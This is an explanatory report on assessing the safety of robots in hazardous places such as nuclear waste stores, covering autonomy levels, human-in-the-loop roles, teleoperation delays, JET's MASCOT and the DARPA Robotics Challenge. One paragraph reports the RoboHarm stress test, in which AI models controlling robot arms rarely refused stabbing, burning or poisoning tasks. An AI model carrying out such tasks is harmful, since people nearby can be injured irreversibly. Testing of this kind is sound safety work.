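# Assessing the safety of robots and their operators in hazardous environments

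## What roles can a person have in running a robot?

Robots work in places that would injure or kill a person, such as inside nuclear plants, in burning buildings, on the sea bed and in space. The nuclear industry adopted them early. In 1948 Raymond Goertz and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built a mechanical arm that copied the movements of an operator's arm and passed the forces back to the operator. This let the operator handle radioactive material from behind a shielded window. Later designs replaced the mechanical linkage with electric drives and radio, so the operator could work from much further away. Software has since taken over part of the steering and, in some machines, some of the decisions.

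Someone always has to drive the robot, watch it, or send it out and wait for it to return, and someone has to repair it. Which of these jobs people keep affects what can go wrong and how hard it is to show that the robot is safe.

### A robot in a waste store

Inspecting barrels of radioactive waste is a real, large-scale job. The Sellafield site in north-west England accounts for about 85% of the UK's nuclear waste, according to *Safe-ROS* (2025), a paper on software for robots in safety-critical places. Several research groups have worked on robots for this task, and their versions of it can be combined into one example.

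In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), a Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled commercial robot with laser ranging, has to bring back images good enough for people to analyse. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a similar vehicle visits four fixed points in a store, measures the radiation at each and sends the time-stamped readings to a remote station. The simulated rover in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) also photographs the barrels, which may have a cut in the metal or only a rust stain.

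Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, describe a robot that comes across what looks like a leak, with liquid spreading towards its wheels. The liquid may be contaminated, or it may be water. Someone or something has to judge which it is, decide whether the robot should take a closer look or retreat, and work out whom to tell.

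### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous machines

A machine can run unattended without being autonomous. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by university researchers and staff of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. An automatic system gives a pre-programmed response to an input. An adaptive system uses feedback from its surroundings to keep some quantity at the desired level. An autonomous system chooses what to do based on its own goals and its model of the situation.

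They use a robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The automatic model follows the same path every time, and the adaptive one spends longer on the dirtiest patch. The autonomous one might put off cleaning because someone in the house is asleep. In the waste store, an automatic robot would drive a fixed line and take a picture at every stop. An adaptive one would also adjust its speed to the measured dose rate. An autonomous one could abandon the round to go back to a barrel that looked wrong.

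The boundary is less clear than in the vacuum cleaner example. A robot that turns into the next aisle when its way is blocked may be obeying a single written rule or weighing dozens of options, and an onlooker could not tell which. For safety, it matters more whether anyone could list the robot's possible choices beforehand. Fisher and colleagues point out that engineers can check the robot's behaviour against such a list if it exists. If no list is possible because the surroundings are only partly known, engineers have to find grounds for trusting the way the robot decides.

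### Who senses, decides, acts and recovers

Any inspection round requires four jobs: sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do, doing it, and recovering when something breaks. The usual names for control arrangements are shorthand for who does each job.

| Arrangement | Senses | Decides | Acts | Recovers from faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The person, on the spot | The person | The person, with a tool or machine at hand | The person, on the spot |
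| Teleoperation | The robot's sensors, with a person reading them | The person | The robot, command by command | The person, as long as the link works |
| Supervised autonomy | Mostly the robot; the person sees a summary or a video feed | The person sets tasks and settles the main choices; the robot fills in the details | The robot | The robot stops or falls back; the person sorts it out |
| Variable autonomy | Depends on who has control | Whoever has control | The robot | Either; the handover can itself go wrong |
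| Full autonomy | The robot | The robot, within limits that its designers set | The robot | The robot if it can, otherwise a retrieval crew |

Direct control is the old way of working. An inspector walks down the aisle with a camera on a pole, sees a puddle and steps round it. The inspector sees the conditions first-hand but is directly exposed to the radiation.

Teleoperation means continuous control of a robot from a distance, using cameras and other sensors. (Some engineers reserve "remote control" for when the operator can see the robot directly.) At the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in England, a team of five operators worked a two-armed machine called MASCOT that let them feel the forces on its arms. In the store, the operator sits at a screen with a joypad, notices a dark patch in the picture, decides that it is probably water and steers round it. The operator makes every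 decision, but depends on the robot for accurate pictures and on the link to carry commands correctly. Situational awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening around the robot and what will happen next. In teleoperation, it depends entirely on information received through the link.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out tasks that a person sets, watches and can interrupt. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 as "supervisory control". Fisher and colleagues describe a drone inspecting an oil platform. The operator marks points of interest, and the onboard software plans and flies the route. The waste-store operator would likewise tick barrels on a map. If the robot met the puddle, it might stop and ask for instructions, or drive round it and report it.

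How much supervision a robot needs varies a great deal. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, describes four levels. At the lowest, a person sets a target state and the robot maintains it. At the middle levels, the robot does whole tasks under continuous supervision. At the highest, it works as reliably as a human expert and consults a person when it finds that it needs to, so its own assessment determines when the person looks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), which includes a nuclear inspection case, lists among its open questions how to guarantee a robot's fallbacks, such as stopping and warning the operator when it cannot find a way through, or retracing its path when it loses communication.

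Variable autonomy lets control pass between person and robot during a mission. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, describe an interface that lets the operator either steer with a joypad or click a point on a map for the robot to drive to. They call the system human-initiative if only the operator can switch between these modes, and mixed-initiative if the software can switch too. In their trial with a physical robot, the mixed-initiative system led to conflicts in which operator and software competed for control. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, gives "adjustable", "sliding" and "shared" autonomy as other names for variable autonomy, while Chiou and colleagues reserve "shared control" for systems that blend the commands of person and software at the same time.

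In full autonomy, the robot does the whole task and makes all the decisions without an operator. Nobody is watching when it reaches the puddle, so it has to classify the liquid, decide whether to approach and choose whom to inform. If its designers never considered liquid on the floor, its response will depend on its general rules or training. Li holds that real-world autonomy is always supervised, and that more dangerous work is supervised more closely. That may well be true of the planning beforehand and the review afterwards, but not necessarily of the round itself.

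People usually become involved again when something breaks. The robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* has three modes: Patrol; Caution, in which it keeps to its route at reduced speed; and Emergency Retrieval, in which it stops where it is and waits for someone to recover it. An underwater robot for inspecting pier supports, another case in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, returns to the surface when its battery runs low or a fault occurs, an option that a robot in a waste store doesn't have.

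Robots in hazardous places have often had more autonomy than their owners were willing to use. According to Chiou and colleagues, some of the robots that went into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the 2011 meltdowns had autonomous functions, but the people in charge did not trust these functions and had operators drive the robots manually.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

People who run industrial operations call a system end-to-end when it handles a job from start to finish without staff. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes such a system as carrying out the entire process, often including detecting that a task needs doing, without anyone intervening, supervising or approving. In this sense, an end-to-end inspection robot is fully autonomous.

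In machine learning, the same phrase describes a software design in which a single neural network turns sensor data into motor commands, with no separate modules for mapping, planning or steering. Such a network is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules.

A robot can be end-to-end in one sense without being end-to-end in the other. One robot could drive using a single big network while an operator watches every metre, ready to press the stop button. Another could spend a week alone in the store, running separate modules and hand-written rules. End-to-end operation removes the person who might catch a mistake, while end-to-end machine learning removes the boundaries between modules where an engineer might inspect the software.

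### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, a motor acts, and the sensor measures again. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the loop vocabulary, traces the human's inclusion to a diagram by Sheridan and colleagues that extends such a loop to include a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes three other histories of the phrase: in aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's feedback becomes training data.

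A person is in the loop when they must act or give approval before the robot takes a given step. They are on the loop when the robot acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. They are out of the loop when the robot acts alone. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) draws the same distinctions for software agents, but allows occasional guidance when the human is out of the loop.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as "on the loop" if every run of the process reaches a decision without them by default, but in at least one possible run their intervention prevents, changes or overrides that decision. This suggests a practical test, which is to check what the robot does when the operator doesn't respond. If it waits at a puddle until someone presses "proceed", the operator is in the loop. If it drives on after ten seconds without a response, the operator is on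 the loop, however the button is labelled. One weakness of the on-the-loop role is that the robot behaves the same way whether the operator watches carefully and rightly never intervenes or falls asleep.

One robot can combine these arrangements, with the operator approving each new aisle but only monitoring the driving within it. Partly for this reason, *Humanwashing* objects that labels putting a human "in, on or even next to" the loop tell a reader little about what the person controls. It also distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. Someone who receives the robot's pictures but has no working way to stop it is in the loop only in the sense that a colleague copied into an email is. The objection to the labels seems right to me when they are used alone, but it applies much less once a description names the step in question and what the person can do about it.

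### Scales of autonomy

Many engineers prefer to describe a person's role with a number. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the original scale in 1978, for undersea teleoperation. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell anyone. A person is in the loop at level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, and on the loop at level 6, where the computer announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. In 2014, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers proposed a scale for robots, with ten levels from manual operation to full autonomy. The level depends on who senses, who plans and who acts.

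No scale is generally accepted. Luckcuck and colleagues note that engineers often adapt the levels for driverless cars to other machines. They consider this far from ideal, and they urge anyone who quotes a level to name its scale. Without the scale, "level 4" is ambiguous. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it means that the computer picks an action and a person decides whether to carry it out, whereas on the car scale, as Li summarises it, the vehicle drives itself and needs human decisions only in rare cases.

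Even when the scale is named, a single number doesn't show which functions have been delegated to the robot. Suppose one barrel robot drives itself while a person studies every photograph for cuts, and another has a human driver but uses a neural network to pick out the damaged barrels. Both are "semi-autonomous", and a single-number scale might well give them the same or similar levels. But the first can ram a barrel because of a software error, while the second can miss a leak for months, so evidence about one would be almost no use in assessing the other. The answers to Beer, Fisk and Rogers's separate questions preserve this difference, provided that people report them along with the level.

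### Who can be harmed

Luckcuck and colleagues expect the risk from robots of this kind to fall mostly on workers. They define an operator as someone who gives the robot instructions or direction, and a user as anyone who interacts with it, whether or not they are an employee. The "responsible person" is whoever is legally responsible for the robot, and may never go near the store.

A robot protects its operator only if the operator is far enough from the hazard. At Fukushima, plant workers drove robots for hours at a time in protective suits, with radiation alarms going off around them.

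Maintenance workers handle the robot up close, and it may have brought contamination out with it. The white paper asks developers to show that people can safely reach the robot, or safely remove it, even after some or all of it has failed. Rescuers do a similar job at greater risk. If a robot breaks down between two rows of barrels, somebody may have to enter the area it was sent into so that people could stay out, and retrieving it can cause more exposure than the inspection prevented. Bystanders include intruders as well as legitimate workers, such as an electrician whom nobody told about the robot's round, and a robot that detects a person may not be able to distinguish between them.

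A robot can also harm people indirectly by damaging the facility they are in. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot that misreads its sensors and damages vital infrastructure, endangering other people in the facility. If the damage lets radioactive material escape from the site, it also affects the public.

### Basic safety terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The contents of the barrels are a hazard with or without a robot, and a heavy vehicle moving among the barrels adds another. Driving the vehicle more slowly lowers the risk but doesn't remove the hazard. Luckcuck and colleagues want hazard assessments to cover ethical hazards too, and warn in particular against letting a robot's monitoring data be used to surveil its operators.

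Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the real need. If the specification calls for a photograph of every barrel from two metres away, a robot that takes those photographs passes verification. It still fails validation, and may be useless, if an inspector can't see a hairline cut in them.

A safe state is a condition that the robot can enter after a fault without causing further danger. Standing still is the obvious example, unless the robot is blocking the only exit. A runtime monitor is software that checks whether the robot stays within set limits while it works, such as a maximum speed near the barrels. A guard is a simple protective device, independent of the robot's control system, that prevents a hazardous action. One example is a hard-wired switch that cuts power to the motors when the robot reaches the end of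 an aisle.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated place. So a case for driving the barrel robot by hand through one store does not cover letting it drive itself there, or driving it by hand through another store with narrower aisles.

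## Why is a robot harder to assess than other AI systems?

The claim that robots are a harder case than other AI comes from practising engineers and the trade press. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* covers robots that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It states that the dynamic between people and robots, or any other automated system, makes physical AI "more challenging than most" sectors. Physical AI means AI that senses and acts through a machine. The reporter makes this comparison before quoting Andrew Johnson, a safety engineer at the chip designer Imagination Technologies. Johnson says a robot may have a human in the loop, or may do a whole job itself in a very hot or radioactive place. In either case, he wants engineers to remember human factors, meaning how people perceive, decide and err when they use equipment.

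The article is undated, but Semiconductor Engineering ran it as a top story in its November 2025 newsletter. Neither Johnson nor the reporter gives data, so the claim is a practitioner's judgement, and "challenging" could equally mean hard to build or hard to prove safe. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, Johnson also lists the usual stages of safety assurance, from hazard analysis to certification, and adds "the dynamic with humans" for robotics.

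Whether a robot is harder to assess depends on which AI system it is compared with. Suppose the waste store also uses three AI systems without bodies. A chatbot answers staff questions about handling rules. A decision-support tool marks photographs of barrels that may have a cut, and an inspector decides what to do about them. A software agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands to other programs, updates the inventory and books transfers between stores.

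### Timing between person and machine

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent at a tournament in Moscow. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the arm takes one of the boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to move. The Washington Times (2022) adds that the boy had quickly put a piece on the square the arm had just cleared, and that the arm caught his finger when it reached for the new piece. Adults took about 15 seconds to free him.

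Chess officials mostly blamed the boy. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had hurried and, according to Information Age, that the children had instructions to wait for the robot to finish. Another official, Sergey Smagin, said in The Moscow Times (2022) that it was the robot's first incident in 15 years of play. The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin suspected a software error, according to The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022).

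If the officials are right, the arm and the boy both moved normally, and he was hurt because the arm was picking up a piece while he was putting one down. The robot's safety depended partly on a seven-year-old remembering to wait in the middle of a game. Tests in which every opponent waited would have found nothing wrong, however many games they covered, and 15 years of play against patient opponents may have been equivalent to such a test.

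Other AI systems also depend on their users. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study of AMIE, a chatbot for medical diagnosis, with 159 scenarios and 20 primary care physicians. AMIE performed strongly, but the patients were trained actors using text chat, so the results may not transfer to routine care. The paper concludes that comparisons need to specify the model, interface, setting and users, and the same applies to robots.

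Unlike the other systems, a robot can move at the same time and in the same space as a person. The chatbot responds only after its user finishes typing, and the inspector can look at a marked photograph later. The software agent might clash with a colleague who is editing the same inventory record, but databases have locks that stop two parties from changing one record at once. Nothing similar stops a person and a robot from reaching over a chessboard at the same time. On this point the engineers' claim holds up well, at least for robots that share a space with people. A robot alone in a store doesn't raise quite the same problem, but an operator who steers it through a delayed video link faces a similar one.

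### Two parties that adapt to each other

Johnson also mentions people working with a machine that keeps changing because of machine learning. People's behavior around the machine changes too. An electrician who has seen the barrel robot stop for people twenty times may start walking in front of it, and a supervisor may stop watching closely. If a software update then lengthens the robot's stopping distance, a test with a cautious volunteer would miss the danger, because the volunteer wouldn't walk in front of the robot as the electrician might.

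Some robots may soon adjust to individual people. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, describe assistants that estimate a person's workload, attention or trust from behaviour, gaze or brain signals, so that a robot could adjust its autonomy to match. Zheng and colleagues also consider human behaviour too changeable for designers to list every possibility in advance. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the field lacks systematic tools for finding safety weaknesses in how people and robots interact. Experiments are difficult too, partly because they count as research on human subjects, and researchers cannot ask volunteers to risk injury by repeatedly provoking a heavy machine.

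At hazardous sites, though, mutual adaptation is a weaker reason than it sounds. Chatbot users also form habits, and the company behind a public chatbot has little control over who uses it. The inspector may come to trust the decision-support tool too much, and the people who work with the software agent may stop checking its bookings. A nuclear site, by contrast, can freeze its robot's software and train a small crew to use it.

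### Harm that nobody can undo

Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI* that AI without a body can cause harm, but not direct physical harm, whereas a robot's mistake can injure someone immediately and irreversibly. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* similarly contrasts a text model, which needs a person to carry out physical harm, with a robot, which doesn't. In the waste store, a worker can recognise the chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, and the inspector can overrule the decision-support tool.

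The risk of irreversible harm makes a robot harder to assess because it raises the amount of evidence needed and rules out an easy way of getting it. Severity alone doesn't make a machine hard to assess, since an engineer can assess a paper guillotine in an afternoon even though it can take off a finger. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. The company behind a chatbot can often release it with known flaws and correct it as complaints come in, but a robot manufacturer can't rely on injuries to show what needs correcting.

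A software agent is closer to a robot here than to a chatbot. If it deletes the only record of what a barrel contains, the record cannot be recovered. If it books the wrong transfer and a crew carries it out, the harm is physical. The important difference is therefore whether a person has a real chance to catch an error before it takes effect. People often have no such chance with robots or with agents that have wide permissions.

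### Few trials, and a place that may have no copy

A robot trial takes minutes, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts a typical evaluation of a robot that handles objects at 10 to 60 trials. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each control program, so the usual test is far too small to detect even that difference. By contrast, the chatbot's developers can run thousands of questions overnight, the decision-support tool can work through an archive of old photographs, and the software agent can practise on a copy of the inventory system.

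Simulation is an obvious but partial remedy. Rev Lebaredian of the chip company Nvidia, whom Semiconductor Engineering also interviewed, wants robots to go through "millions and millions of hours" of it before they get a physical body. But models trained in simulation often behave differently in the real world, which Perlo and colleagues call the "reality gap". *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a statistical method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. It gives tighter bounds on the robot's real success rate than the real trials alone, provided that the simulator predicts reality well enough. Checking this requires real trials in conditions like those of the job.

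Such trials are impossible at some hazardous sites. An inspection robot might be the first thing to enter a building since it collapsed, so engineers cannot build a replica of the rooms beforehand. Fisher and colleagues observe that engineers who prove properties of a robot's controller rely on mathematical models of its surroundings, and that nobody knows how inaccurate those models are for distant or hazardous places.

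An orderly waste store is much easier to reproduce for testing, because its owner has drawings and can set out dummy barrels in a spare shed. The Joint European Torus, for instance, has an In Vessel Training Facility that its operators also work remotely. A software agent that deals with outside suppliers faces conditions that no test copy fully reproduces, because the suppliers' staff and software keep changing. The difficulty of reproducing the place of use therefore depends at least as much on whether the site is known as on whether the system is a robot or software.

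### Evidence for each level of control

Fisher and colleagues sketch how safety and effectiveness change from direct human control through remote control and semi-autonomy to full autonomy. Safety rises sharply as soon as the person leaves the danger area. Effectiveness drops at the same step because fast, accurate remote control is very difficult, especially with a delayed link or a poor view. Effectiveness may recover as the robot takes over local decisions, which it can often make sooner and with better information than a distant operator.

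The curves illustrate views that Fisher and colleagues describe as "often anecdotal", rather than plotting data. They use "efficiency" in the text but "effectiveness" in the diagram, and the two differ because a slow inspection can still be a good one. The safety curve reflects the operator's distance from the hazard. It leaves out the risk to the crew that has to fetch a broken robot, and any damage the robot does to the plant. The sketch is still useful for its main argument that each step needs different evidence. Once the robot makes the difficult decisions, verification has to be much stronger because no person is there to fall back on.

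The table uses this report's names for their levels. Formal verification means mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property.

| Arrangement | Evidence that Fisher and colleagues list | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The usual reliability checks for a computer-controlled machine | The person is exposed to the hazard |
| Teleoperation | Physical tests; operators' opinions of the system; simulation for testing and training; formal verification alongside these | The operator's limited view and stress; mistrust when the robot does something unexpected |
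| Supervised autonomy | Proofs that the controller is stable and avoids obstacles; tests on a virtual copy of the robot; formal verification of simplified models; hardware and field tests late in development | Losing the link; safety settings that may need recalibrating for every mission |
| Full autonomy, with a list of permitted decisions | Formal verification, scenario tests and runtime monitoring, all to show that the robot keeps to the list | Whether the robot notices its own faults; whether it can explain its decisions |
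| Full autonomy, without such a list | Formal verification that the robot tries to make the right decision and considers the important factors | Nobody can guarantee what a decision will lead to; who is responsible is unclear |

This progression suggests that the human dynamic is not the main reason robots are hard to assess. If it were, a robot working alone in a locked store should be the easiest to assess, but Fisher and colleagues ask for the most verification in that case. Without an operator, there is one less source of uncertainty but also no fallback. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, reaches a similar view from driverless cars. It says that more automation requires more validation, better fallbacks and more monitoring after release, so a less automated machine with a narrow job is sometimes the more practical product.

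The table may also understate the problem for other kinds of robot. Fisher and colleagues cover only inspection and exclude deliberate contact with people or objects, which they call "complex and contentious". A robot that cuts pipes or lifts barrels would need further evidence about its effects on what it touches.

### Where a robot is easier to assess

Engineers can limit what a robot is physically able to do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* recounts that, until recently, industrial robots had large safety zones around them to keep people out of reach. An assessor can rule out most injuries from a fenced robot by checking the fence and its gate switch, without predicting how the robot will behave. Where people and robots share a space, Exponent recommends limits on speed, force and torque. A chess robot needs very little force to lift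 a pawn, and a grip limited to that force would probably not have injured the boy's finger, no matter who moved too soon.

Such limits hold no matter how unpredictable the software is. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which researchers gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to do five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs limits. That is sensible, and it also helps the assessor, since measuring a motor's maximum force is simpler than predicting whether a model will refuse. But a force limit would not stop an arm from pouring the wrong chemical.

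Rachman and colleagues count around 5 million industrial robots in use, and also report that most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines for repetitive work such as spray-painting cars. Safety engineers have standards for these machines that are better established than any for software agents. These standards include ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO 13849 for the safety-related controls of machinery, and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general.

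These standards give less help with the newer parts of a robot. Some explicitly exclude AI from the most safety-critical functions, according to the same Imagination Technologies engineer in Semiconductor Engineering. An assessor can use them to approve a robot's brakes and emergency stop, but still has no accepted way to approve the neural network that controls where it drives. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, the researcher Robey says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots, because designers could anticipate most of the risks, but expects AI-enabled robots to need several layers of protection.

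Even so, the software agent in the waste store's office may well be harder to assess than the robot among the barrels. The robot can only drive, turn, stop and take photographs, and its motors limit its speed. An agent that writes and runs its own commands on live systems has no such short list of actions. It may act on messages from strangers, and it can issue hundreds of commands before anyone reads the first. Its owner can restrict its permissions, which is the nearest equivalent to a fence, but an agent with permission to book transfers can still send lorries and people to the wrong place. If the robot takes orders from that agent, the fence and the speed limit still work, but the assessor also has to consider every order the agent might give.

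## What can go wrong when a person drives the robot from a distance?

An assessor of a teleoperated robot has to examine each point where the operator's picture of the scene or commands to the robot can go wrong, but does not have to predict what software will choose. *Workshop Report* (Luckcuck, 2019) records a meeting where British nuclear operators, engineers and regulators discussed such robots. They worried that a wrong instruction or a control fault could make a robot damage itself or the walls that contain the radioactive material.

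### Around the control loop

Suppose an operator is steering the waste-store robot past a barrel that juts into the aisle. The robot's camera covers only a narrow cone, so the operator can see the barrel ahead but not the one beside the rear wheel. A single camera also conveys depth poorly, so a small gap nearby can look the same as a wide one further away. An inspector in the aisle could lean sideways to check, but the operator has to move the robot or use another camera.

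The communication link carries the camera's picture to the control room with some delay and often with less detail. If the link freezes, the last picture of an empty aisle looks the same as a live one. The operator may also have to combine several views, including one from a sideways-facing camera, where "left" on the screen is not the robot's left. Deciding what to do takes more time, so the operator acts on a picture that is already out of date.

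The operator can also send the wrong command. Many control units have separate modes for driving and for moving the arm, so an operator can move the controls correctly while the unit is in the wrong mode. Even when the command is right, the robot's wheels may slip. If a corner of the robot touches a barrel, the operator cannot feel it and will find out only if a camera covers that corner.

The operator's lack of touch matters most when the robot handles objects. One case in Luckcuck's report is a remote-controlled arm inside a glovebox, a sealed container for working on radioactive material. The arm is so powerful that its operator could break the container by accident, which would be harder to do by hand. Nuclear buildings have many barriers designed for human strength.

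### Why operators move, wait and look

Suppose a robot is driving towards a barrel at 0.3 metres per second. Pictures take half a second to reach the operator, and commands take another half-second to reach the robot. When the screen shows the robot at the right stopping point, it is already 15 centimetres past it. It travels another 15 centimetres while the stop command is on its way. The robot therefore overshoots by 30 centimetres, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts and while it brakes.

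An operator who knows the delay can press stop early, which works on a straight run if the delay is constant. If the delay varies between half a second and a second and a half, the stopping point varies by 30 centimetres. Steering is harder because the operator turns, sees no response, turns further, and then has to correct for both turns, and the correction is also a second late.

Operators usually handle the delay by moving the robot a little, stopping, waiting for the picture to catch up, and looking before they move again. If an operator drives for two seconds at a time, waits for one and looks for one, the robot covers 3 metres in five steps and 20 seconds. Driving without stopping would take 10 seconds. With a three-second delay, the same five steps take 30 seconds. Delay slows arm work more because the movements are shorter. Forty half-second movements take 20 seconds, but a one-second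 delay adds 40 seconds of waiting and a three-second delay adds two minutes.

This habit keeps the robot safe as long as nothing else around it moves. If an electrician steps into the aisle while the robot is driving, the operator sees the electrician late, and the stop command takes more time to reach the robot. An assessor therefore has to calculate the stopping distance using the longest delay, or require a sensor on the robot that cuts the motors without waiting for the operator.

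### Giving the operator a sense of touch

MASCOT, the two-armed robot in the Joint European Torus (JET), restores the operator's sense of touch. The operator moves a second pair of arms in the control room, which push back when a robot arm meets a surface. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this lets the operator react much faster to a misaligned bolt. In VRROOM's *This Haptic Slave Robot Helps Keep JET Online*, an engineer on the project stresses that the feedback must come with little delay, so that an operator fitting a wall tile can feel it lock into place. A push that arrives late opposes a movement the operator has already finished, and can set the arms swinging.

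*Remote Handling Operator Training at JET* (Collins, Wilkinson and Thomas, 2013) describes how much organisation remote handling takes. Each arm of the MASCOT robot has seven joints and can carry up to 20 kilograms. A 12.5-metre jointed boom carries MASCOT into the vessel, and a 9.4-metre boom brings tools and parts. The team of five consists of an operations engineer, who leads it, a deputy, one MASCOT operator and two boom operators. In 2012 the team worked two shifts a day, six days a week, which required 19 trained people.

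Most trainees can operate MASCOT safely under constant supervision after 22 hours of practice, spread over three weeks to limit fatigue. Only about one in three becomes a primary operator, who does the most difficult jobs, and reaching that level can take two years. Nuclear Engineering International reports an average of three months' training, which probably refers to an earlier stage. Applicants steer a simulated boom one joint at a time and must keep it at least 200 millimetres from the vessel wall.

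The team rehearses each job on a full-scale mock-up, and the results can change the procedure, the tools or the component. World Nuclear News' *Twin robots practice rescuing each other in fusion machine* describes practice games of Jenga and drills in which one MASCOT robot rescues its stranded twin. If such a rescue works, nobody has to go in to fetch the failed robot.

The operators rely on 16 camera views and a virtual model of the vessel that shows where the machines are. The model is useful where the cameras have no view, but it shows the vessel as it was when last measured. Luckcuck mentions that heat and the forces of the plasma can warp the real vessel.

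Collins and colleagues count more than 21,500 hours of remote work inside JET over 16 years. This is strong evidence that operators can do delicate work remotely for a long time if the workplace is well documented and has a replica, and if the team can exclude most trainees from the hardest jobs. They don't report errors per hour, so we can't use their record to estimate an error rate for another site. The remote work continues now that JET has closed. World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET* reports that operators will eventually remove more than 4,000 tiles and components, some weighing several hundred kilograms.

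### Operator errors under pressure

In June 2015, the US military research agency DARPA held the Finals of its Robotics Challenge on a mock disaster course in Pomona, California. Twenty-three teams entered robots, many of them humanoid. In each run, a robot had one hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, do a surprise task, cross rubble or uneven ground, and climb stairs.

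The organisers of the DARPA Robotics Challenge deliberately degraded the communications. The only link that was always on carried about 9,600 bits per second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than 80 seconds to send. Operators therefore couldn't steer every joint. They typically marked a valve or a door handle in an image, and the robot planned the movement and kept its own balance. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, conclude that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous.

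Atkeson and colleagues also found that all of the top six teams had major operator errors, each of which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The operators' haste seems to have contributed to these errors, although no robot moved fast enough to lose control because of its speed alone. The researchers had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem. Afterwards they considered the operators "the real issue", but also credited them with the robots' good performance.

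This conclusion rests on videos of the runs and on reports that teams volunteered about themselves. Atkeson and colleagues had also competed. Nobody counted how many commands the operators got right, so the finding is not an error rate. People were not the only cause of failure. Three teams had software bugs that extensive testing had missed, and the winning team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

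Some failures involved the communications link between operator and robot. One robot, CHIMP, reportedly lost communications while driving, even though a full connection was scheduled at the time, and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues observe that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself. Their own robot had software that froze it when it detected a loss of balance, which prevented several falls by giving the operator time to step in. They consider a robot useless for disaster recovery if people have to go in to rescue it. Of the teams that attempted every task, they think only their own and CHIMP's would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, over the two days.

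Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) collected evidence more systematically in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. Observers watched 20 of the teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course. The researchers divided the tasks into subtasks, classified these by complexity, and recorded attempts, times and critical incidents. They then correlated the results with features of each team's control method. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the abilities of operator and robot, and when their displays combined data from several sensors and let the operator change the viewpoint. The teams also had different robots and different amounts of practice, so these correlations don't prove that a better display alone would have helped.

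Humanoid robots have improved much since 2015, so the falls are a poor guide to current machines. A five-day German exercise suggests that the problems with poor video and high workload are more relevant today. KHG, an emergency organisation that Germany's nuclear industry set up in 1977, invited robotics researchers to train as operators, and they described the exercise in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. The main robot, Telemax, has wheels, retractable flippers, a six-jointed arm and four cameras. Its control unit has a touchscreen for changing modes and a 10-inch video display. KHG's robots have no autonomous functions, and the operators sit in a truck with filtered air. A second, smaller robot always follows the first to give an outside view, which partly makes up for the operators' lack of depth perception and narrow field of view.

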